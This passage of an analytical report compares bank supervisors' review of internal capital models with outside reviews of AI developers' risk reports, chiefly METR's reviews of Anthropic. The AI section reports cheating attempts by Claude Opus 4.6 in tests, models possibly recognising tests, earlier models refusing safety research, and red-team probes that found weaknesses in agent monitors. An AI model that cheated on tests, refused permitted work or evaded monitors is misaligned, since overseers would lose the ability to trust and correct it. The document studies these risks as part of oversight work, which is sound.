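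The committee's reasons were that internal ratings had become too complex, that nobody could compare the results across banks, and that banks could not model some kinds of loan robustly. When the committee consulted on the changes in March 2016, Thomas Hoenig of the FDIC said banks' internal ratings were "usually gamed pretty easily", according to *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs* on the trade site Risk.net.

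The 2016 plan would have ended internal ratings for lending to banks and the very largest companies. The final version let banks keep their PD estimates for these borrowers, although a PD is also hard to test when almost nobody defaults. Even so, Committee data reported in *A-IRB to lose credit risk reach under Basel III* suggested that the share of RWA that banks in the Americas produce with internal models would fall from 67% to 40%.

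### How the output floor works

The output floor of 72.5% applies to a bank's total RWA, so it limits the combined effect of all the models that remain.

The lender with €10 billion of loans to unrated companies and no other business has a capital floor of €580 million. Its modelled requirement would be €400 million at a PD of 0.63% and €542 million at a PD of 1%. Both are below the floor, so which of the two PDs is right no longer affects the lender's capital requirement. The PD matters only if it could be higher than about 1.1%.

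If the same lender had a second business with RWA of €8 billion under either method, its standardised total would be €18 billion and its floor €13.05 billion. With a PD of 0.63%, the modelled total would be €13 billion, so the floor would add only €4 million of capital, compared with €180 million before. The company-loan model would be just as doubtful, but the second business would remove almost all of the floor's protection, so a supervisor would still have to check the model.

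In its 2016 consultation, the committee considered floors from 60% to 90%. The final figure of 72.5% was a compromise between governments whose banks relied on models to different degrees, and was not calculated from how wrong the models were. The committee phased the floor in over several years.

The EU has softened the floor further. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. A low PD estimate can therefore lower the floor, which is supposed to limit the damage from such estimates. If the lender with one business lowered its estimate from 0.63% to 0.5%, its floor would fall from €7.25 billion to about €4.7 billion and its capital requirement from €580 million to about €377 million.

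### The US proposal of March 2026

Under current US rules, the largest banks calculate their capital ratios with both the standardised approach and their own models, and must comply with the stricter result. This works like an output floor of 100%. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to replace both calculations with a single standardised one, called the expanded risk-based approach. It would apply to the nine largest and most international US banking groups, and other banks could opt in.

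*Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reproduces the agencies' tables of estimated effects on those nine groups. The figures are RWA in billions of dollars, and the totals are after small deductions.

| Type of risk | Current standardised approach | Current approach with internal models | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
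| Operational | no separate charge | 1,745 | 927 |
| Derivatives counterparties' credit quality | no separate charge | 280 | 207 |
| Market | 453 | 453 | 546 |
| Total | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

Banks' credit models produced risk-weighted assets (RWA) 32% below the standardised figure. Their operational risk models produced nearly twice as much RWA as the proposed formula would, so dropping those models would help the banks. The standardised approach already gave the higher total, so the banks would mostly be losing a calculation that did not determine their combined requirement.

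The agencies' reasons resemble the Basel Committee's. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) lists reflecting risk better, reducing complexity, increasing consistency between banks, and making it easier for supervisors and markets to assess capital. In a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, staff members Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model-based approach had added "complexity and burden without commensurate benefits", and that the annual stress test would keep requirements sensitive to risk. The Federal Reserve runs that test with its own models, so the largest banks would still hold capital against modelled losses, but the supervisor would do the modelling.

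Banks' own ratings would keep one important role. A company loan would get a weight of 65% if the bank's rating system classed the borrower as investment grade, meaning unlikely to default, and usually 100% otherwise. A bank that reclassified the borrowers on $1 billion of loans as investment grade would therefore usually cut its RWA by $350 million and its minimum capital by $28 million. Because of this, the agencies would require banks to use these ratings in their business decisions and to have them independently validated at least once a year. SR 26-2, issued four weeks later, no longer sets a frequency for validation.

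### Market risk models without a floor

The agencies would still allow banks to use models for market risk, but supervisors would have to approve them for each trading desk. The consultancy Forvis Mazars described these models as remaining "in a more controlled and verifiable form". Supervisors can backtest them within a year, which they can't do with models of rare defaults or lawsuits.

The US proposal has no output floor, even though a floor would still affect requirements for market risk. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposal, objected that the agencies would instead use the standardised result as a cap. Suppose trading is a bank's only business and the standardised method requires €100 million in capital. Under the Basel rules, a model that gives €60 million leads to a requirement of €72.5 million, and one that gives €130 million leads to €130 million.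 Under the US proposal, the requirements would be €60 million and €100 million.

The cap could keep banks from giving up models that measure more risk than the standardised method, since those models would otherwise raise their capital requirements. But the Basel Committee forbids banks to move desks to the standardised approach merely because it requires less capital, and the cap would give them the same reduction automatically.

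In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that weaken the rules and warned of a "race to the bottom". Aiken and colleagues estimated that the large-bank proposal alone would raise the nine groups' core capital requirements by 1.4%. With the accompanying cuts to the surcharge for the most important banks and to stress-test losses, requirements would fall by 4.8%.

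No final rule had appeared by 6 December 2026. The Federal Reserve had scheduled a vote on final versions for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

### Delays in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK kept more room for models than the United States plans to, but postponed the new market risk rules. In June 2025 the European Commission delayed them for a second time, to January 2027. The UK's PRA also chose January 2027 for most of the Basel package, but gave banks until January 2028 for the new internal models for market risk. Both wanted to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage while US plans remained unclear.

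The US proposal did not settle the matter, because it had no effective date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money to start work. A regulator that waits for its rivals keeps in use the older models whose weaknesses the new rules were meant to fix.

### Simple rules against models

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simple rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, without solving the equations of its flight. Haldane argued that regulators should also use simple rules, because a model with many estimated parameters and a short history tends to fit chance patterns in past data. The Basel rulebook had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600.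 Among about 100 large banks, the simple ratio of capital to total assets before the crisis distinguished those that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not.

One weakness of that comparison is that most of these banks did not face a binding leverage limit at the time, so they had little reason to manage the ratio. If the ratio became the main requirement, banks could satisfy it while replacing safe assets with risky ones, and it would probably predict failure less well.

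Defenders of models similarly argue that standardised weights can drive away safer borrowers. Suppose a bank can lend €100 million to either of two unrated companies, one with a PD of 0.1% and the other with a PD of 2%. The Basel formula, with the same LGD and R as before, requires €1.1 million of capital for the safer loan and €8.3 million for the riskier one. A flat weight of 100% requires €8 million for either. If each euro of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than borrowed money, the flat weight adds about €690,000 to the yearly cost of the safer loan, or 0.7% of its value. The safer company may then borrow elsewhere, leaving the bank with a riskier mix of loans.

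The US agencies partly accept this argument. Aiken and colleagues said that excessive requirements for ordinary banking such as mortgage lending may have driven some of it to firms outside bank regulation. The proposal would address this with a more detailed table of weights, which would, for instance, distinguish mortgages by the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

A shared table of risk weights can also lead every bank into the same mistake. From 2001, US rules typically assigned a weight of 50% to mortgages that banks kept, but 20% to top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages. Banks' internal models played no part in setting those weights. Banks could reduce their required capital by holding the securities instead, and many did. The securities then caused heavy losses in 2007 and 2008. Banks' own models can share errors too, as their VaR figures did in 2007, but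 they at least allow banks to reach different estimates.

Banning models may also leave banks knowing less about their risks. In *US credit risk modellers prepare for life after IRB*, an article on Risk.net, a senior modeller said that chief risk officers were already reluctant to keep paying for internal ratings that might not count towards capital. Leitner and Yilmaz's theory predicts this effect when a bank gains less from building models. However, banks still need to price loans, so a bank that stops modelling once the capital saving disappears was probably using its model for little else.

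The Basel Committee kept models but used minimum inputs, the output floor and the leverage ratio to limit what a bank can gain from them. Supervisors then need less certainty about each model, because a bad one can do less harm. The limits have to be tight enough to reduce that harm. According to the agencies' figures in Debevoise, leverage requirements for the nine US groups were 99% as large as their risk-based requirements until the end of 2025. A November 2025 reform reduced that share to 77%, and all the pending proposals together would bring it to about 81%. The US would then rely on market risk models with no output floor and a weaker leverage limit.

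### What supervisors can check and what banks will fight for

Regulators have tended to ban the models that are hardest to test rather than those with the most faults. In the ECB's review, models for retail and small-business loans had slightly more findings per investigation than models for low-default loans, and most of the retail LGD models had severe faults. The committee still let banks estimate LGD for retail loans, where inspectors can check the estimates against thousands of defaults, but stopped them from doing so for large companies. This decision is better evidence of a real technical judgement because European banks had strong reasons to oppose it.

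The US agencies also proposed to end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, first in a 2023 plan that would have raised capital requirements sharply. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), that plan failed because of opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors. The 2026 proposal would lower requirements overall but still end the use of these models, for nearly the same stated reasons. The abstract of the 2023 plan in the Federal Register and the OCC's 2026 bulletin use almost the same words.

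Two sets of regulators with opposite aims on capital banned these models, which suggests that neither thought them worth checking. But the banks had little reason to defend the models, because the standardised approach already set most of their requirements and their operational risk models were expensive. The bans therefore show that supervisors distrusted the models, but not that distrust alone would have been enough to ban them if banks had had billions to lose.

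The politics is easiest to see in the output floor. The 2023 plan included one, according to Davis Polk's *US Basel III Endgame Proposed Rule* (2023), and the 2026 plan leaves it out. Nothing published in between showed that market risk models had become more reliable, but the officials in charge had changed, and so had their view of how much capital large banks should hold.

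## How AI developers' risk models are reviewed now

An *AI risk model* is a developer's account of how its system could lead to serious harm and how likely each step is. Outsiders usually have no official figure to compare with the developer's estimate, because there is no standard table of risk weights for AI systems. Bank regulators could fall back on such a table when they stopped trusting a kind of model.

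### A chain of claims

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, published one example in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend, mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Several things have to go wrong before hidden misalignment leads to catastrophe, and Anthropic describes the likelihood of each in words.

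| Step | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The model has strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| The model is severely misaligned in all situations and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards prevent the catastrophic harm that would follow | Somewhat likely |

Two careful readers can reach quite different overall estimates when the probabilities are given only in words. If "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" 2% and "somewhat likely" 60%, the chance that all three steps go wrong is 0.2 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.6), or about one in 600. With 30%, 5% and 55%, which fit the words about as well, it is about one in 150. Multiplying is also valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. For example, safeguards that usually work may fail more often against a model that is good at acting covertly.

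The middle step rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a study of how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But if a new model could fool the behaviour tests, its predecessors might have fooled theirs too.

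Anthropic also claims that it has considered enough of the ways a disaster could happen. A bank does not have to make such a claim about its credit model, because the Basel formula already defines the loss.

### From the estimate to the release

Developers use these arguments to decide whether a system needs stronger safeguards. Eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published safety policies by February 2025, according to *Updates* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

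Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. One covers AI systems that could take over AI research, because progress could then outpace the work of making it safe. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy to measure the ability of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide that the model was below the threshold.

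A developer that stays below its threshold avoids extra safeguards, so, like a bank, it has a reason to prefer a low estimate. The developer also sets the threshold itself, whereas a bank cannot change the 99.9% confidence level in the capital formula. Anthropic, for example, revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

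Anthropic did not need approval from anyone outside the company to release Opus 4.6. It said it would publish its report on the risk of sabotage by the model shortly after the launch, and outside reviewers finished reviewing the report weeks after customers began using the model.

### What the research papers say is missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what a state-of-the-art AI risk model is. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how often each part breaks, but a general-purpose AI system works in settings that nobody can list in advance, and its decisions are hard to inspect.

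Jackson and colleagues compared two proposals. One builds scenarios and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked events in which the chance of each event depends on the ones before it. These links can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages and an AI system succeeds at each 30% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. If all three stages need the same skill, so that success at the first raises the chance at each later one to 70%, the whole attack succeeds 14.7% of the time.

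Experts often have to guess numbers like the 30% and the 70%, and Jackson and colleagues reported that getting well-calibrated estimates from them is difficult. Jackson and colleagues also listed validation among the open questions. Banks have similar trouble estimating default rates for loans that almost never default, but they can pool data and wait for more defaults, whereas waiting for data on AI catastrophes would mean letting them happen.

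*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps by cause. In some cases, scientists have not agreed on a method. In others, AI companies' practices do not fit established risk management, or companies fail to apply an accepted method. For example, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A reviewer can insist on such a list today, but cannot supply a method that scientists have yet to agree on.

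Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing developers was ahead of the science. Cotra wrote that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. The ECB's inspectors could prove a fault most easily where the rules prescribed a method. Reviewers of AI risk models have almost no such rules, and mostly have to argue about whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

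### The first outside review, 2025

METR has done most of the published reviews of developers' risk arguments. The developer chooses METR but does not pay it in the usual sense. METR is funded by donations, and the companies give it free access to their AI models. It cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that it had never taken payment from such companies for running evaluations.

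In its first review, METR examined Anthropic's 2025 report on *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company may later have under its own policy, and published it with two reviews, one by METR and one by Anthropic staff.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, from 20 August to 28 October. METR saw the report's full text, Anthropic's internal review and some unpublished test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It was able to interview only one, whose account broadly matched those answers.

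The checklist revealed a mistake. Anthropic had said that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out an answer. This matters because a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide bad intentions there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

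METR agreed the risk was very low but thought Anthropic was too confident, because the model might hide a bad aim without writing anything down, or might behave well because it recognised a test. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues and the final version listed 12. Anthropic settled some of the issues by changing its report, but METR also added new ones between the two versions.

METR could not directly verify some figures, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

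### Two reviews in spring 2026

METR had three weeks to review Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, about a tenth as long as an average ECB on-site investigation takes. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections were that Anthropic had not properly studied whether the model could tell that it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It also pointed to bad behaviour that the company's assessment had missed. For instance, METR had found 19 cheating attempts by Opus 4.6 in its own tests and five by the previous version, though it had searched for them somewhat differently in the two models.

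Anthropic's private answers to METR settled some points and raised doubts about others. For example, Anthropic said that one of its sabotage experiments was flawed and that the model was probably worse at hidden sabotage than the published result suggested. This was good news about the model, but it made METR slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. They disagreed more about the strength of the evidence than about the conclusion. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, just as a year without defaults is of little use in estimating the default risk of a portfolio of very safe companies.

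The second review, between 6 March and 27 April, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and concentrated on the staff survey. Anthropic had written that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But five of the 16 had at first answered otherwise. Three thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and two thought it already could.

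Anthropic contacted those five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR (2026), this was a significant presentation error.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk. The Federal Reserve had similarly warned that users of bank models seldom challenge results that suit them. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

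The survey could not have settled the question in any case, because its lowest answer was "<50% chance". Sixteen people could all choose it while believing the risk was 40%. METR asked for an option below 1%, a larger sample and more neutral wording. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, mainly because of METR's own tests and the model's record in public use. METR's updated version of the review assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result.

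Anthropic could have vetoed publication on both occasions but did not. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticed. The larger weakness was limited coverage. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, for which it said it lacked the expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with such weapons had been off for a large group of contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A risk model that assumes a filter is on will be wrong wherever the filter is off, even if its reasoning is otherwise good.

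### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was not truly independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to step aside, but METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared building with some of them.

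The strongest criticism concerns authority. A bank cannot send the ECB's inspectors away, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need any one developer's goodwill to pay its staff, but it does need that goodwill to get access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the new access had begun. It requires expertise and independence, and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

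Reviews of the August report show how much the terms of review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the old terms. They described their review as relatively lightweight and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They published in October, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

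METR had months and far more data to review the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Under the policy in force since July 2026, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than twofold. The company was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just under twofold, which it thought more likely too high than too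 low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that were the best estimate, with a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 44%. Summarizing the result as "less than two" would then be correct but would leave out the nearly even chance that the true figure was higher. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

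The public cannot check who is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. METR could still state its conclusions and describe what was missing, and it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bank supervisors also keep most of their files secret, but they have the power to act on what they read.

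There are arguments for and against developers keeping information from outside reviewers. One argument for secrecy is that a reviewer who holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for attackers. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Other outside checks

Outsiders have also tested individual safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found weaknesses. These tests are closer to an ECB inspector's work than a written review is, because the tester tries the safeguard instead of reading about it.

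METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The pilot is the closest thing so far to the ECB's practice of examining several firms in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic used its results in the Opus 4.6 report, which acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused to help with safety research in the institute's tests. In that case, the institute mainly provided evidence about the models' behaviour, and Anthropic interpreted it in its own risk argument.

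Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did include a review by Claude, its own AI, of the company's misalignment assessment.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale threats to public safety. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, asks signatories to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues noted that the Code does not define these methods. The Code also expects signatories, in most cases, to bring in independent outside evaluators.

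Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission can reject a risk estimate only indirectly, by finding that the assessment behind it falls short of the Act. Without an agreed method, its officials would have to show that a company's judgement was unreasonable, which is the position the Federal Reserve's examiners were in at Silicon Valley Bank.

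California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A wrong estimate that is reasonable and made in good faith does not violate the ban on such statements, and the law gives no official the power to reject it.

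New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, is due to take effect in January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and reports of incidents. The act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, but developers will not need the office's approval to release a model.

### How the arrangements compare

The table rates each arrangement on the three conditions for effective challenge and on access to evidence, because the three conditions are no use to a reviewer who cannot see the evidence. New York is missing because its law has not yet taken effect.

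| Arrangement | Competence | Independence | Influence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal stress-testing team | Strong: testing the company's safety evidence is its job. | Weak: its members are Anthropic employees. | Unclear: Anthropic published its 2025 review, but releases do not depend on METR or the public accepting it. | Strong: it can read the redacted text. |
| METR's 2025 pilot | Strong: its questions exposed a mistake about training. | Partial: it took no fee, but Anthropic chose it. | Partial: Anthropic revised its report, but the models were already in use. | Partial: it saw the full report but interviewed only one employee. |
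| METR's reviews of spring 2026 | Partial: it found the survey's flaws but lacked expertise in biological weapons. | Partial: Anthropic could veto publication. | Partial: METR dropped eight issues after Anthropic revised the sabotage report. | Partial: it read summaries of the survey follow-ups, not the conversations. |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Strong: METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports. | Partial: the veto still applied. | Weak: the review came out two months after the report. | Weak: the reviewers saw only the internal report. |
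| METR's assessment of automated research, autumn 2026 | Strong: it worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's figures. | Partial: Anthropic chose it and redacted most of the key evidence. | Partial: it could dispute the threshold in public but not enforce it. | Strong: Anthropic shared the private report and extensive internal data. |
| European Commission | Unproven: it has no agreed method to judge estimates against. | Strong: developers neither choose nor pay it. | Strong on paper: it can order a company to withdraw a model. | Strong on paper: it can demand documents and evaluate models. |
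| California under SB 53 | Unproven: the law does not require officials to test an estimate. | Strong: developers do not choose the officials. | Weak: the state can punish false statements but cannot reject an honest estimate. | Weak: the state mostly receives summaries. |

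## Which parts of the bank regime could work for AI developers

A bank supervisor who doubts an internal capital model can compare it with outcomes, raise the bank's capital requirement, or return the bank to the standardised approach. People who review AI developers' risk models have few such tools. Whether they could get them depends on what made each tool work for banks and whether AI developers are in a similar position.

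### Outcome data

Suppose an AI system has run for *n* independent periods without a serious accident. Pluto and Tasche's bound for loans without defaults works here too. At 95% confidence, the highest accident rate per period, *p*, that is still plausible is:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system runs for n years without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on its annual accident rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 system-years without an accident. A mortgage lender with 30,000 customers collects that many borrower-years in one year. If AI companies ran 100 different systems at once, they would need 300 years. Fifty system-years without an accident would support only a claim that the rate is below 6% a year.

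Running more copies of one system adds little, because the copies share the same flaws. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reached a related result about groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. In their mathematics, the shared model is a common risk that stays the same size however many agents a firm adds.

Reviewers can still collect data on events that happen more often than catastrophes. If testers make 300 independent attacks on a safeguard and none succeeds, the safeguard probably fails less than 1% of the time against attacks of that kind. Real attackers may find a kind of attack that the testers did not try.

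A developer could also forecast something it can count, such as how often its monitors will catch an agent getting around a restriction in the next million tasks. If it forecast 10 cases and counted 40, chance would not explain the gap, and outsiders would know that the developer had misjudged its system. The count would also fall if the monitors got worse, so somebody would have to plant known violations and check how many the monitors caught. Like a backtest of one-day VaR, this would test how well the developer understands ordinary failures but provide little evidence about the rarest ones.

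### A fallback and a price for doubt

A supervisor can refuse a bank's model without proving that the bank is dangerous, because the bank can carry on lending with standard risk weights. AI has no agreed equivalent of those weights. An official who rejects a developer's estimate has to choose between blocking the system and letting it go ahead. Both are extreme, and an official with moderate doubts will probably let it go ahead.

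One possible fallback is a standard set of safeguards for any system that a developer cannot show to be below a danger threshold. Some developers already do part of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. But OpenAI set both the threshold and the protections itself. Banks' standard risk weights work because the same table applies to every bank, even though the table is crude and was badly wrong about mortgage securities before 2007. A crude standard list of AI safeguards could also work if developers found it burdensome enough to want to prove that they did not need it.

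Supervisors can also respond to smaller doubts about a model by requiring more capital. The ECB usually multiplied the default probabilities it doubted by between 1.1 and 1.2, which raised capital requirements a little and let the bank keep using the model. Capital works well for this because supervisors can require it in any amount, compare it across banks, and rely on it to absorb losses if the estimate proves wrong.

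For AI, the closest substitutes are limits on what a system may do and how many people may use it. Nagaraj and Lee adapted the bank formula for expected loss, so that expected harm is the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, times the severity of the harm, times its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of a harmful action that costs €10,000 for each account it reaches, and it can reach 50 accounts. The expected harm is €5 per task. If the developer limits the agent to five accounts, the expected harm falls to €0.50, so the limit has much the same effect as a tenfold multiplier.

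The substitution fails when harm cannot be undone. Capital pays for losses after they happen, but it cannot reverse the release of a pathogen. Nagaraj and Lee proved that if a reviewer cannot stop an action in time, no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention against irreversible harm. In their scheme, choosing how tightly to contain an agent takes the place of setting aside capital, as a bank does. A safety margin for the worst AI risks therefore has to take effect before the harm occurs.

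Staged release could also work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days can reveal common faults. To act as a penalty for doubt, the stage would have to be longer when there was more doubt. For example, a developer could widen access only after 30,000 varied tasks without a specified failure, which supports a rate below 1 in 10,000 per task. A reviewer who doubted the evidence could ask for 100,000 tasks.

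### Permission

Banks accept the burden of proof and open their files to inspectors because approval saves them money. Few AI laws require developers to seek approval before release, so an official who doubts a developer's estimate has to make the case against it, often without access to the developer's files.

In 2023, GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that rules for the most capable systems might include licences. The campaign group ControlAI wants to let only developers that meet safety requirements proceed. Wills proposed a narrower condition in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer agreed to supervision. The supervisor would gain access to the files without having to approve each risk estimate.

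This would license the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also proposes laws that cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Bank supervisors both oversee the whole bank and approve individual capital models. For AI, one clear advantage of overseeing the company is that oversight can cover the months when developers use new models internally before customers do. A check only at release would miss whatever went wrong in that time.

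### Who could challenge a developer's experts

Supervisors would also need staff who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one. The best evidence on how reliably anyone can do this is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested judgements of proposals for AI safety research.

The researchers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each group of three proposals. Each person scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner, and revised the scores. The team then compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

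The experts agreed 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49% of the time across all comparisons afterwards. Agreement after discussion rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the expert reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping pairs in which one expert was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts agreed 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs for which another expert had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

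The experts could agree and still be wrong, and proposing research is a different task from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each, which a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* said was too little for a considered opinion. METR spent three weeks on a single report, so its judgements are probably steadier than theirs.

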